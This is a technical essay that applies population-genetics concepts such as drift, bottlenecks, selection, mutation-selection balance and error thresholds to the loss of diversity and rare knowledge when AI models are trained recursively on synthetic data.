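Effective size predicts how fast heterozygosity falls, but it can be a poor guide to how many rare alleles are lost. Allendorf and colleagues imagine a clearcut that leaves one ponderosa pine out of a stand of 500. The tree carries 5,000 seeds that were fertilised by pollen from the whole stand. Half of the seeds' gene copies come from this one mother, so the effective size is only about 4 and the seeds lose about 12.5% of the heterozygosity. But the other half are 5,000 random copies from the original population, so nearly every allele survives.

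Grouped outputs can behave similarly. Suppose each prompt has one typical answer, which the model draws once. Each output repeats that answer about 95% of the time and is otherwise a fresh draw. Two outputs in a group both repeat the answer about 90% of the time, so r is 0.9 and the effective size is again 1.1 million. Yet the billion outputs include about 51 million fresh draws. The chance of losing an item with a frequency of one in ten million is as follows:

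| Generation | A billion outputs in groups | 1.1 million independent outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 89% |
| 2 | 70% | 93% |
| 3 | 89% | 95% |

Because of the fresh draws, the item almost always survives the first generation, but usually in only about five copies, compared with about 100 in a billion independent outputs. The next model therefore gives the item a much lower probability than it had before, and most of the remaining copies soon disappear. Effective size is useless for the first generation here but fairly accurate by the third. A developer who checks only the first synthetic dataset for missing items could easily overlook the problem.

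### When the sample size changes

Heterozygosity falls by a fraction 1/n in each generation, so the smallest generations account for most of the loss. Over t generations of sizes n₁ to nₜ, the effective size is the harmonic mean,

nₑ = t/(1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + … + 1/nₜ).

If nine generations have a million samples each and one has a thousand, the ordinary average size is about 900,000, but the harmonic mean is about 9,900. The ten generations together still lose only about 0.1% of the heterozygosity.

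The harmonic mean has the same weakness with rare items. An item with a frequency of 0.1% has a 37% chance of being lost in the generation of a thousand samples and almost no chance of being lost in the other nine. Ten generations of 9,900 samples each lose the same heterozygosity, but the item's chance of disappearing is only 18%. Concentrating the loss of heterozygosity in one generation roughly doubles the risk to this item. Allendorf and colleagues describe an experiment in which England and colleagues found the same pattern in fruit flies. Over 57 generations, some populations went through a short, severe reduction in size and others through a long, mild one, both designed to give an effective size of 100. Heterozygosity ended up similar, but the short, severe reduction left fewer alleles.

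An example from Deffner and colleagues shows how easily effective population size gets confused with current population size. A population of 1,000 fell to 10 for one generation, ten generations ago, so its effective size is about 92. If each learner has a 10% chance of inventing something new, they calculate from this effective size that the population should hold 41 variants. But 41 is too low, because 1,000 learners would invent about 100 new variants in every generation. The number of variants depends on both the current and the effective size.

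### What one small generation removes

A bottleneck is a generation with an unusually small sample. When it starts a new population, geneticists call the result a founder effect. If a model trains on only 100 samples, they keep 99% of the heterozygosity on average, but an item with a frequency of 1% has a 63% chance of appearing at least once, and an item with a frequency of 0.1% has a 9.5% chance. If the next dataset has a million samples, the surviving items will have thousands of copies each, but the others will still be missing.

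The total loss depends on how many alleles are rare. Fuerst and Maruyama (1986), in *Considerations on the Conservation of Alleles and of Genic Heterozygosity*, criticised earlier calculations for assuming that all alleles start out equally common. In real populations, many alleles are either very common or very rare. The very common ones survive almost any bottleneck, while the rare ones mostly disappear when the founders are chosen, with slower losses in later generations. Populations founded separately from the same source tend to resemble one another because they keep the same common alleles.

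Word frequencies are at least as uneven. Suppose a language has 50,000 words that follow Zipf's law, so that the hundredth most common word is a hundredth as frequent as the most common one. A dataset of 100,000 independently drawn words would keep 99.999% of the heterozygosity but only about 39% of the vocabulary, so even a fairly large dataset can be a bottleneck for rare words.

Rare alleles and rare facts can be worth keeping. Fuerst and Maruyama respond to the view that rare alleles are mostly harmful and perhaps not worth saving by pointing out that mutation and drift alone produce many rare alleles that are no worse than common ones. In a population with a heterozygosity of 0.10, about 14% of the alleles above a frequency of 0.1% are still below 1%, with no selection against them. Similarly, a fact can be rare in text without being less likely to be true. A minor composer's year of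 birth is rare because few people write about the composer.

Simulations based on real animals show the same gap between the two measures. *Maintenance of Genetic Diversity in an Introduced Island Population of Guanacos* models a herd of guanacos, wild relatives of the llama, founded by 15 animals from a mainland population. The average number of alleles per gene fell from 12.8 to 9.1, a loss of 29%, while heterozygosity fell by 3.5%. A second bottleneck about 25 years later cut the number of alleles to roughly half the original but did not affect heterozygosity. The gap also appears in field data. Allendorf and colleagues cite a study by Pinsky and Palumbi in which overfished populations had about 2% less heterozygosity and 12% less allelic richness than other populations.

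### How recovery speed affects the loss

Nei, Maruyama and Chakraborty published the standard theory of bottlenecks in 1975. It adds a second variable to the number of founders, which is how fast the population grows afterwards. If generation i contains nᵢ gene copies, the share of heterozygosity that survives is the product of all the yearly or generational factors,

(1 − 1/n₁)(1 − 1/n₂)(1 − 1/n₃)…

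Growth makes each factor closer to one than the last. The theory's standard cases, which Memorial University's *Effect of Bottlenecks on heterozygosity (Chakraborty et al. 1975)* summarises, start with two or ten animals and let the population either double or grow by 10% per generation. If growth continues indefinitely and no new mutations occur, the product gives these results:

| Founders | Heterozygosity kept, doubling | Heterozygosity kept, 10% growth |
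|---|---|---|
| 2 animals (4 gene copies) | 58% | 5% |
| 10 animals (20 gene copies) | 90% | 57% |

A population that starts with ten founders and grows slowly loses about as much genetic variation as one that starts with two and grows quickly. The slowly growing population stays small for many generations, and each of them is in effect another bottleneck. New mutations eventually restore the lost variation, but Allendorf and colleagues note that this takes about as many generations as the reciprocal of the mutation rate, or ten million generations at a rate of one in ten million.

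Slow population growth after a bottleneck also removes alleles. *High major histocompatibility complex class I polymorphism despite bottlenecks* simulates ten zebra finches colonising the island of Timor from a mainland population with 35 alleles of an immune gene. About four alleles remained with 10% growth per generation, six with 20% and ten with 50%. The real Timor population has ten. With 100 founders, the simulated population kept more than 21.

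A training pipeline can recover from a bottleneck much faster than any animal population. A model trained on 100 samples can generate a million new ones the same day, so a single small dataset removes about 1% of the heterozygosity and a large share of the rare items, with little loss afterward. Repeated small datasets remove more. If a developer runs 20 rounds of training on 1,000 new outputs each, an item that starts at a frequency of 0.1% has about a 91% chance of disappearing, compared with 37% after one round.

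### Likely bottlenecks in training

One likely bottleneck is distillation, in which a smaller student model trains on the outputs of a larger teacher. In a set of 10,000 independent outputs, an item that the teacher produces once in 10,000 tries has a 37% chance of being absent. The risk is higher if the outputs resemble one another. A student that starts with no other knowledge could not recover the missing item, but one with pretrained weights might, as Le's experiment suggested.

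Because n counts samples, not models, using a single teacher does not by itself reduce the effective size to one. But a larger sample will not bring back an item that the teacher never produces. Such gaps could spread widely because many models share the same ancestors. Gilestro notes that the model-sharing site Hugging Face passed three million models by 2026, most of which derive from a few foundation models by further training, distillation or merging. This resembles a founder effect, except that developers can add data that the founders lacked. Training on several teachers can also fill the gaps if the teachers have lost different items.

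A short list of prompts may be the easiest bottleneck to overlook, because the finished dataset can still be huge. Synthetic versions of web text commonly contribute tens of billions to trillions of tokens to pretraining, according to *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026). A trillion tokens is a billion documents of 1,000 tokens each. If a model wrote them all from a million prompts, their effective size might be only about a million. Rephrasing a different human-written page for each document should give a much larger effective size, because each document then has its own source.

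Synthetic data is also used heavily in alignment, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions and behave acceptably. Gilestro cites documented pipelines in which more than 98% of the alignment data was synthetic. Schaeffer and colleagues consider the loss of diversity a real problem already, and they cite a study that found alignment reduces the conceptual diversity of language models. Lower diversity makes two outputs more likely to agree, but that alone does not establish a low effective population size, because alignment may consistently favour certain answers, which would be selection, or make outputs repeat one another by chance, which would speed up drift.

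Greco and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Hugging Face in which the choice and diversity of rephrasing prompts strongly affected how well the trained models performed. This would be expected if the prompts limited the effective size, but better prompts could also help by producing clearer text, and benchmark scores do not measure how many rare items survive. The software that Greco and colleagues describe lets a developer draw some attributes of each record, such as a fictional person's age, from a chosen distribution before the model writes anything. The frequencies of those attributes cannot drift between generations, because the developer sets them afresh each time. Whatever the model fills in can still drift, at a rate that depends on r. A developer cannot infer r from the number of tokens in a dataset and has to measure it by comparing outputs within and between prompts.

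## Selection by sampling settings, filters and rankings

Unlike drift, which has no direction, selection pushes an item's frequency the same way every generation. Suppose a filter keeps 50% of the answers that lack a particular item and 40% of those that contain it. Each generation then multiplies the item's odds, p/(1 − p), by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, and an item that starts at 10% falls to 1.2% after ten generations. This calculation does not depend on the sample size n. A larger dataset follows the predicted decline more closely, which makes the loss more certain.

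Developers usually choose a setting or filter for a purpose such as cleaner text or crisper pictures, and certain items become rarer as a side effect. Few developers intend to remove those items.

### Sharpening

Before a language model picks each word, a setting called temperature can reshape its probabilities. In the standard formula, which Riis also uses, word i gets the new probability

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T),

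where T is the temperature. T = 1 changes nothing, while a lower T moves probability towards the words that were already likely. For two variants with shares p and 1 − p, the sum cancels and the odds become [p/(1 − p)]^(1/T). Sampling therefore multiplies the log-odds by 1/T. The next model learns the sharpened shares as if they were the true ones, and sampling from it at the same temperature multiplies the log-odds again.

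At a sampling temperature of T = 0.8, each generation multiplies a variant's log-odds by 1.25. A variant that starts with a 10% share has log-odds of −2.20, which fall to −2.75, −3.43 and −4.29 over three generations. Its share falls to 6.0%, 3.1% and 1.4%, even without sampling noise.

Sharpening reduces a variant's odds by a larger factor as the variant gets rarer, whereas the filter multiplied the odds by the same number every generation. Suppose a variant has 1,000 copies among a billion samples and a single alternative has the rest. Under drift alone, the variant would have about even odds of lasting 2,900 generations. At T = 0.8, its expected count is 32 after one generation and 0.4 after two. With a trillion samples, the variant would start with a million copies and last a thousand times as long under drift, but at T = 0.8 its expected count would still fall below one in the fourth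 generation.

Temperature acts on the choice of the next word in its context, so its effect on an item depends on whether the item is the minority choice there rather than on how rare it is overall. After the name of a minor composer and the words "was born in", the correct year may be by far the likeliest continuation, and a low temperature makes it likelier still. But when a model begins a list of composers, the minor composer's name is less likely than Mozart's, and a low temperature makes it rarer. A model could therefore answer direct questions about the composer correctly while its output mentioned the composer less and less, leaving a successor trained on that output with little to learn from.

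Some settings remove continuations in a single generation. Top-p sampling drops the least likely words, for example everything outside the most likely 95% of probability. At T = 0, the model always picks the most likely continuation. If 60% of texts continue a phrase one way and 40% another, the next generation's training data contains only the first. Riis proves that two repeating patterns can both persist at T = 0 only if they never pass through the same context, because the model always continues a given context the same way.

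A network can also sharpen without any such setting, as Gilestro's image autoencoder did. Gilestro trained it on handwritten digits, sorted into thirty kinds by digit and stroke thickness, and then trained a fresh copy in each generation only on its predecessor's drawings. After fifteen generations only one kind remained. Drift alone would have eliminated the others more slowly.

### When selection outweighs drift

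Selection removes a fraction s of a rare item's frequency in each generation. An item with k copies therefore loses about sk copies to selection per generation and gains or loses about √k at random. The random changes are often larger at first, but they partly cancel, so over t generations they add up to only about √(kt), while the losses to selection add up to skt. The losses to selection overtake the random changes after roughly 1/(s²k) generations. Drift alone takes on the order of k generations to remove the item, so selection determines the outcome if k is well above 1/s. For a common item, k is comparable to n, and the condition becomes the usual rule in genetics that s must be well above 1/n. If the samples resemble one another, the effective size replaces n.

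A formula that Motoo Kimura published in 1962 shows how quickly selection outweighs drift as an item's disadvantage grows. With 1,000 samples, an item at 10% has a 10% chance of eventually taking over under drift alone. A disadvantage of s = 0.0001 lowers that chance to 9.1%, s = 0.001 lowers it to 3.5%, and s = 0.01 lowers it to about one in 76 million.

With a billion samples, a disadvantage of one in a million is enough to determine what happens to a common item. But a fact with three copies will probably be lost by chance long before such weak selection matters. Sharpening is an exception because the disadvantage it imposes, s, grows as an item gets rarer. For a variant with a frequency of one in a million and a single rival, s is 97% at T = 0.8 and 13% at T = 0.99. Even at T = 0.99, selection outweighs drift once the variant has more than about eight copies.

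### Truncation selection in image generators

Yoon and colleagues found strong selection in a procedure that many hobbyists use. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator, on a few hundred to about a thousand pictures of one kind, such as Pokémon drawings or celebrity portraits. The fine-tuned model drew one new picture for each original caption, and they used the new pictures to fine-tune another copy of the original generator. They repeated this for six generations while varying a dozen settings, one of which had by far the largest effect.

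That setting is the classifier-free guidance scale. An image generator of this type starts from noise and removes it step by step, and at each step it makes one prediction with the caption and one without. It then combines them as

without caption + g × (with caption − without caption),

where g is the guidance scale. A larger g exaggerates whatever the caption changes, which gives crisper pictures that match the caption better but vary less. At g = 7.5, a common choice, later generations had saturated colours and repetitive patterns. At g = 1 they became blurred. The best value was 2.5 for the drawings and 1.5 for the photographs. At 7.5 the difference between the two predictions also grew with each generation, so the same scale was exaggerating a larger difference each time.

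Drift is much too slow to explain this, since six generations of 1,000 independent images would remove about 0.6% of a trait's variance. Larger samples also helped much less than they would if drift were the cause. Yoon and colleagues tried portrait sets of 100 to 2,000 images. The small sets deteriorated sooner, but all were badly degraded by the sixth generation. Drawing five images per caption instead of one delayed the damage by about one generation.

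They explain the results with the model that breeders use for continuous traits. If a dairy herd averages 20 litres of milk a day and the breeder keeps only cows that average 26, the daughters will not average 26, because some of the difference came from feed or luck. The breeder's equation is

μₜ₊₁ − μₜ = h²(μ′ₜ − μₜ),

where μₜ is the average in generation t, μ′ₜ is the average of the selected parents, and h² is heritability, the share of the variation that offspring inherit. With h² = 0.3, the daughters average 21.8 litres.

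Truncation selection keeps only the animals within a certain range of the trait. Yoon and colleagues assume that it leaves a fraction c of the variance and that each new generation adds a fixed environmental variance σ_E². The total variance then settles at σ_E²/(1 − c), while the average keeps moving in one direction at a speed that does not depend on n. If selection keeps the top 5%, c is about 0.14 and the average eventually rises by about 0.31σ_E per generation. Under drift, by contrast, the average of a bell curve wanders and comes to rest as the variance vanishes.

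This result assumes that all the variation left among the selected parents is heritable in the next generation, including the part due to environment. Most breeders would reject that assumption. It introduces new heritable variation in every generation, which keeps the average moving. The assumption may be reasonable for images, since an image model trains on the finished picture without any record of which features were accidents, but it makes the process less like genetics than the equation suggests.

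They used the amount of fine detail in an image as the trait. They measured it by splitting each image into coarse and fine patterns and summing the power of the fine ones. The simulated averages followed the measured ones over six generations of Pokémon drawings when selection kept the top 5% for g = 7.5, roughly the middle half for g = 2.5 and the bottom 30% for g = 1.

The match is a weak test of the theory. Yoon and colleagues took the starting average and spread from the data, but they chose the cut-offs and the environmental variance, and they report no measure of error. The appendix also lists the cut-offs in the opposite order from the main text, and its middle setting keeps 41% of the images, not half. The loop discards no images, so truncation describes what guidance does to the distribution. A better test would choose the cut-offs using one set of images and then predict the results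 for another.

### Preferences and rewards

People also select when they choose which outputs to post. Suppose a generator draws ten kinds of picture equally often, and users look at two random pictures at a time and post an airplane whenever they see one. They post another kind of picture only if neither of the two is an airplane, so the combined share of the other kinds is squared each generation. The share of airplanes rises from 10% to 19%, 34%, 57% and then 81% over four generations.

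Damien Ferbach and colleagues showed in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) that retraining on curated outputs amounts to optimising a preference, even if no one gives the model a score. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) describes an experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, in which simulated users liked airplanes best and the model generated more of them with each round. Real preferences may also change in response to what models produce. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models this feedback and lists diversity collapse among its risks.

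Reinforcement learning makes the selection explicit. The model writes answers, a person or program scores them, and training raises the probability of those with high scores. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the distribution that balances the two:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/τ),

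where τ is the strength of the penalty. This is exactly how a geneticist would write one round of selection, with exp(reward/τ) as the fitness.

The paper concludes that the penalty prevents collapse, because every answer the original model could give keeps a probability above zero. But a nonzero probability gives little protection in a training loop. If τ = 0.1 and an answer scores one point less than its rival, its odds fall by a factor of about 22,000. An answer that started at 10% falls to a frequency of about five in a million and has a 95% chance of being absent from the next 10,000 samples.

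Other work on the penalty is less reassuring. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, a 2026 conference paper, shows that with a weak penalty, or with equal rewards for all correct answers, the target distribution is often concentrated on few answers, so even a perfect training algorithm would produce a narrow model. Under the formula, equal rewards multiply the probabilities of two correct answers by the same factor, so an answer that was a thousand times rarer than the other stays a thousand times rarer. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that diversity declines continuously without a penalty, and that a penalty preserves some of it but lowers accuracy on the training tasks.

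*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the pressure towards mode collapse comes from maximising the average reward, and that the penalty only opposes this pressure. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its probability, so that rare successes count for more. Geneticists call this pattern negative frequency-dependent selection, and it can maintain several variants indefinitely.

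### Mirroring existing text or rewarding quality

Selection can also preserve what drift would destroy. Riis distinguishes descriptive publication, which reproduces the statistics of existing text, from normative publication, which favours text that meets a standard of quality, correctness or novelty. The two have different effects on structure that extends beyond a model's memory.

When trained on the endless text 001001001…, a model that predicts each symbol from only the previous one learns that a 1 is always followed by a 0, and that a 0 is followed by either symbol half the time. Its output therefore contains 000 and 101, which never occur in the original. If the next model learns from this output, the repeating three-symbol pattern is lost. A checker that accepted only text with the right pattern could keep the pattern in the training data, even though the model cannot reproduce it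 reliably. Riis's more realistic example is a mathematical proof, which has to be valid over a much longer stretch of text than a short-memory model can use.

According to the selection theorem, the only stable collections of text under descriptive publication are those that a short-memory model could have generated. Under normative publication, stable text keeps some longer structure if the standard requires it and reweights text gradually instead of applying a hard cut-off. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures the retained structure as the extra bits needed to encode a block of text using the short-memory model's predictions. It is at most L·log₂s bits, where L is the block's length minus the length of the model's window, both in symbols, and s is the number of different symbols.

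Riis compared the two rules in an exact calculation without sampling noise, using five symbols, a three-symbol window and blocks of five. In each generation, 20% of the text came from the short-memory model. Under the descriptive rule, the other 80% repeated the existing blocks, and the divergence fell below 0.00001 bits after 40 generations. Under the normative rule, the 80% came from a fixed target with longer structure, and the divergence settled at 2.57 bits, out of a maximum of 4.64.

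The 2.57 bits are weaker evidence for selection than they seem. A real filter can only choose among outputs that some model has produced, whereas this rule supplied most of the text from a fixed target. In genetic terms, this resembles immigration, so the structure's survival is unsurprising. The theorem covers a wider class of rules, but the experiment does not show that a filter could find the longer structure in the first place.

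Text can also have high divergence but very little variety. In Riis's smallest example, with two symbols and a window of two, the text with the largest divergence is 0011 repeated forever. Normative publication can therefore preserve a demanding form, such as a valid proof, while losing most of the different proofs.

The choice of standard matters too. Gilestro simulated 60 agents under selection for 80 generations and found that agents scored on agreement with one another converged on a wrong consensus. Gilestro notes that this follows from the scoring rule itself, but it is still a reason for caution about popularity rankings, which can reward agreement whether or not the popular answer is right.

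### Hitchhiking

When a useful new allele spreads through a population, the alleles near it on the same chromosome spread too, and the alternatives to them disappear even if they were just as good. Geneticists call this hitchhiking. Sexual reproduction limits it by shuffling chromosomes, which soon separates distant genes. A filter, however, keeps or rejects each generated answer whole. If it keeps an answer for its clear layout, it also keeps that answer's examples, opinions and choice of words, and discards everything in the answers it rejects.

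Filtering can remove rare items by chance or because they tend to occur in answers the filter rejects. A developer might keep the 100 best-formatted answers out of 10,000. If formatting is unrelated to content, the content goes through a bottleneck of 100 samples, and keeping 1,000 out of 100,000 would lose fewer rare items. But if an item occurs mostly in badly formatted answers, perhaps because it comes from old forum posts, its frequency falls in every round and a larger pool does not help.

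In Riis's runs on Conan Doyle, one filter favours words from which the model can continue for several more steps without falling back on a shorter context, regardless of subject or style. With this filter, the model kept its full context for longer, but the text became more repetitive. Well-worn phrases are the least likely to force a fallback, so they spread along with the trait that the filter selected.

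A pass/fail reward could also reduce the variety of a model's answers, even though every correct answer earns the same score. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores possible versions of a model by their pass rate, minus a penalty for distance from the original. Suppose one version gives many different correct answers and passes 98% of the time, while another repeats a few safe ones and passes 99%. If the narrow version is three units further from the original, it scores higher when the penalty per unit is below 1/300. The paper presents this argument as a qualitative prediction. It applies when the network cannot represent the ideal distribution, which contains only correct answers, in their original proportions.

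The most detailed test is *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), in which Karouzos, Tan and Aletras compared released versions of Olmo 3, an open language model with 7 billion weights, from different stages of training. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the original model's diversity.

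| Version | Imitating example answers | Training on preferred answers | Training on rewards | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before it answers | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reward training only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

If selection removed only errors, correct answers would remain as varied as before. Karouzos and colleagues therefore also measured diversity among correct answers alone. They found that 83% of the diversity loss remained on a test of following formatting instructions, 57% to 64% on mathematics, and 38% and less than 10% on two programming tests. Much of the narrowing therefore affected correct answers, as hitchhiking predicts, but the amount depended heavily on the task.

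The losses at each training stage fit hitchhiking less well. The largest came from imitation, before any training on preferences or rewards. The Think model had learned from 2.3 million examples written by only two teacher models. This looks more like a founder effect, although earlier selection may have narrowed the teachers. Reward training alone is the purest case of selection in the table, and it removed just 7% of the diversity. However, the models trained this way solved only 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think. On the same problems, reward training removed 37% of the original diversity from the Instruct model in a single stage, as probability concentrated on the dominant correct method.

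Selection for better short stories left the Think model producing similar stories in more varied words. Judges preferred its stories to the original model's more than 97% of the time. Its score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Counting words would therefore have missed most of the loss in diversity.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a related pattern in models trained on checkable rewards. Training raises a model's chance of solving a problem in one try but often lowers its chance of solving it at least once in many tries, and the model can lose skills it had before. Apparently, solutions that used to turn up only with extra tries have become too rare to find, although they would have earned the reward.

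Drift could also cause some of this loss. Two correct answers with equal rewards are neutral relative to each other, so one can replace the other by chance during training. Drawing more answers per prompt in each training round should slow drift, but should do little against hitchhiking between traits that occur together. Karouzos and colleagues studied finished models, so they could not vary the number of answers drawn during training.

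## Mutation and the balance between errors and filtering

Drift and selection only change the frequencies of items that a dataset already contains, while mutation adds new ones. In recursive training, mutation comes from smoothing and from false content, which arises when a model gets something wrong, such as a date or a quotation, and the next model trains on the mistake. These sources overlap, because a model that gives some probability to every year will sometimes state the wrong one. Smoothing mainly affects the variety of the output, while false content mainly affects its accuracy.

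### Smoothing as a mutation rate

Blythe's learner behaves as if it had heard each of two variants γ more times than it really did. More generally, a learner can add a total of a imaginary observations, called pseudo-counts, and divide them among the items according to its prior. If the prior gives item i a share qᵢ, and the item occurs cᵢ times among n samples, the learner's frequency for it is

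(cᵢ + a·qᵢ)/(n + a) = [n/(n + a)]·(cᵢ/n) + [a/(n + a)]·qᵢ.

The right-hand side means that each new output copies a random training sample with probability n/(n + a) and otherwise comes from the prior, so the mutation rate is a/(n + a). With ten pseudo-counts and a million samples, about one output in 100,000 is a mutation.

In *Utterance Selection Model of Language Change*, Baxter, Blythe and colleagues allow more general errors. Their model has a table of the probabilities that a speaker produces one variant in place of another, so a variant can appear even if its frequency in the speaker's grammar is zero. The table can describe errors that depend on the original variant, such as misspellings that resemble the correct word.

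Mutation adds variety and drift removes it, so heterozygosity H settles where the two cancel. Drift removes H/n per generation. Mutation can raise H only by acting on pairs of identical samples, which make up a share 1 − H of all pairs. If mutations occur at a small rate u and always produce something new, such a pair stops being identical with probability of about 2u. The two forces balance when

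H/n = 2u(1 − H), which gives H = x/(1 + x), where x = 2nu.

Motoo Kimura and James Crow published the equivalent result for animals in 1964. With a million samples and a mutation rate of one in a million, x is 2 and H is 0.67. At ten times that mutation rate, H is 0.95. If mutations come from a fixed prior and are not always new, H is the formula's value multiplied by the prior's own heterozygosity.

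For smoothing, u is a/(n + a), so x is close to 2a when n is much larger than a. One pseudo-count therefore maintains two thirds of the prior's heterozygosity, and ten maintain 95%, whether the dataset has a thousand samples or a billion. This is because a larger dataset weakens drift and dilutes the pseudo-counts by the same factor.

### Variety without knowledge

The variety that smoothing maintains comes from the prior, not the original data. *The evolution of frequency distributions* (Reali and Griffiths, 2009) distinguishes two ways of turning evidence into an estimate. If each learner picks an estimate at random, in proportion to how credible it is, the chain converges to the prior whatever the first learner heard. If each learner uses the average of its beliefs, as in the formula above, the chain converges to a different distribution that depends only on a and n. With two variants,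 nearly all the samples usually belong to one variant if a is below about one, and both variants usually stay common if a is larger. Either way, the outcome gives no information about which variant was more common at the start.

They also ran such chains with people, who learned names for objects from the answers of earlier participants. A bias towards using one name consistently was not visible in a single generation but was very clear after a few. A developer who compares a model only with its immediate predecessor could miss a weak bias too.

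Random error almost never restores a lost fact. Suppose a model has lost a minor composer's year of birth and now picks one of 500 plausible years at random. The correct year will appear in one answer out of 500, but so will every other year, so nothing in the next model's training data favors the correct one. Longer items are unlikely to reappear at all. A ten-word sentence with 20 plausible words in each position has about ten trillion possible versions. If the model produced 10,000 random versions per generation, it would take about a billion generations to produce the original once, and drift could then easily remove that single copy.

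A prior that contains knowledge can do better. In Le's experiment, for example, the pretrained weights probably put rare words back. Such smoothing can restore whatever the weights still hold, but a fact missing from both the weights and the new data stays lost.

Spurious items also persisted in Gilestro's sequence networks. In one of them, a recurrent network, the number of surviving items did not rise consistently as Gilestro added more real data, although the output kept getting closer to the true distribution. Gilestro therefore measured collapse by the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the model's.

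Suppose, for example, that one item has a true frequency of 90% and ten others have 1% each. A smoothing model gives each of the ten 0.01% and the common item 99.9%. All eleven items survive, but each rare one is a hundred times too rare. The divergence is 0.53 bits, compared with zero for a perfect model. However, the divergence is not very sensitive to false content. If a model devotes 10% of its output to invented items and keeps everything else in the right proportions, the divergence is only 0.15 bits, so measuring false content requires checking outputs against the truth.

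### How errors and filtering balance

Suppose that copying turns a share u of correct statements into false ones in each generation, and that a filter then removes a share s of the false ones. False statements never become true again. Let q be the share of false statements just before filtering. The filter discards a fraction sq of the dataset, all of it false, so the correct share grows by a factor of 1/(1 − sq). The next round of copying multiplies it by 1 − u. The correct share stays the same when these factors cancel, which happens when

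sq = u, or q = u/s.

Geneticists call this mutation-selection balance and use it to explain why harmful alleles persist even though selection keeps removing them. With an error rate of 1% and a filter that removes 20% of errors, the share of false outputs settles at 5%, and about 4% of the next training set is false after filtering. A chain that starts without errors reaches 4.4% false outputs after ten generations and then changes little. Without a filter, the share would be 9.6% after ten generations and 63% after a hundred.

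If s is smaller than u, no balance exists. The filter removes errors more slowly than copying adds them, so the correct share falls towards zero. This happens, for example, when the error rate is 1% and the filter removes only 0.5% of errors, however much data the developer generates.

Real filters also reject some correct statements. If correct statements pass with probability φ and false ones with probability ψ, the balance depends only on the ratio ψ/φ, and s = 1 − ψ/φ. A filter that passes 90% of correct statements and 72% of false ones gives the same balance as one that passes all the correct ones and removes 20% of the false ones.

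The balance is probably worse for rare knowledge. A verifier might detect 20% of the errors about Mozart but only 2% of the errors about a minor composer. At an error rate of 1%, 5% of the statements about Mozart would be false, compared with half of those about the minor composer. The model might also make more mistakes about the minor composer, which would raise the false share further.

### The error threshold

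Longer statements are more likely to be copied with an error. If a model copies a 100-token statement with a 1% chance of error at each token, the statement survives intact with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The error rate for the statement is therefore about 63%, and the correct version can persist only if the filter removes more than 63% of the faulty copies.

Manfred Eigen described this limit for genes in 1971. Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005), in *Quasispecies Made Simple*, explain it with two types of gene. Each type has a replacement rate, which is the number of its offspring times the share of them that are free of mutations. The better type persists only while its replacement rate is higher. The point where the two rates are equal is the error threshold. For text, if every intact statement passes the filter, the longest statement that can persist has about

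−ln(1 − s)/ε

tokens, where ε is the error rate per token.

| Share of faulty versions removed | Longest statement at 1% error per token | At 0.1% error per token |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22 tokens | 220 tokens |
| 50% | 69 tokens | 690 tokens |
| 90% | 230 tokens | 2,300 tokens |
| 99% | 460 tokens | 4,600 tokens |

Reducing the error rate tenfold allows statements ten times as long, while raising the share of faulty versions the filter removes from 90% to 99% only doubles the length. The share of intact outputs falls gradually as the filter weakens towards the threshold. For the 100-token statement, about 30% of outputs are intact when the filter removes 90% of faulty versions, 9% when it removes 70%, and none in the long run when it removes 63%.

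A worse version can replace a better one if it is easier to copy, because the comparison is between replacement rates. Suppose a filter always passes a detailed 100-token statement but passes a vague ten-token version only half the time. The detailed statement's replacement rate is 0.37. The vague one survives copying with probability 0.90, so its rate is 0.45, and it takes over even though it passes the filter less often. Bull and colleagues stress that this replacement differs from extinction, in which no type can sustain itself. A training pipeline can always generate more text, so its dataset would stay the same size while the detailed statements disappeared.

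Whether a threshold exists depends on how the filter treats errors. The formula assumes that one wrong token is as bad as twenty, which fits a proof checker better than an editor. *Biological evolution through mutation, selection, and drift* explains that if each error lowers the chance of passing by the same factor, there is no threshold, and accuracy declines smoothly as the error rate rises. With a 1% error rate, and a 5% lower chance of passing for each wrong token, each token would be wrong in about 20% of outputs. A 100-token statement would average about 80 correct tokens, but hardly any copy would be entirely correct.

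Biologists have also disagreed about fatal mutations, which correspond to errors that a filter always rejects. *Error-threshold exists in fitness landscapes with lethal mutants* responds to a claim that a threshold requires the complete absence of such mutations. In the simple model for text, fatal errors are equally likely in intact and faulty statements, so they don't affect the comparison between the two. The threshold then depends on the number of tokens where an error can pass the filter. There would still be a threshold with a test that rejects every program that crashes but passes most programs with subtle mistakes.

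The 37% figure probably overstates the danger for ordinary prose, because many changes of wording leave the meaning intact. If only ten of the 100 tokens affect whether a statement is true, the statement survives copying 90% of the time. A model can also correct an error if it has learned the fact from other sentences, which is equivalent to a mutation back to the original. Bull and colleagues show that with any back mutation the best type never disappears completely, although if back mutation is very rare, the outcome is almost the same as without it.

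### Muller's ratchet

The error threshold applies even to an unlimited dataset. In a finite dataset, chance can also remove the best documents, even when selection is strong enough to maintain them on average. Geneticists call this Muller's ratchet. *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* stresses that the ratchet operates only in finite populations, while the threshold hardly depends on population size.

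Suppose a model rewrites n long documents in each generation, adding U new errors per document on average, and each error lowers a document's chance of passing the filter by a fraction s. The average number of errors per document settles at U/s, and the expected number of documents without any errors is

n·exp(−U/s).

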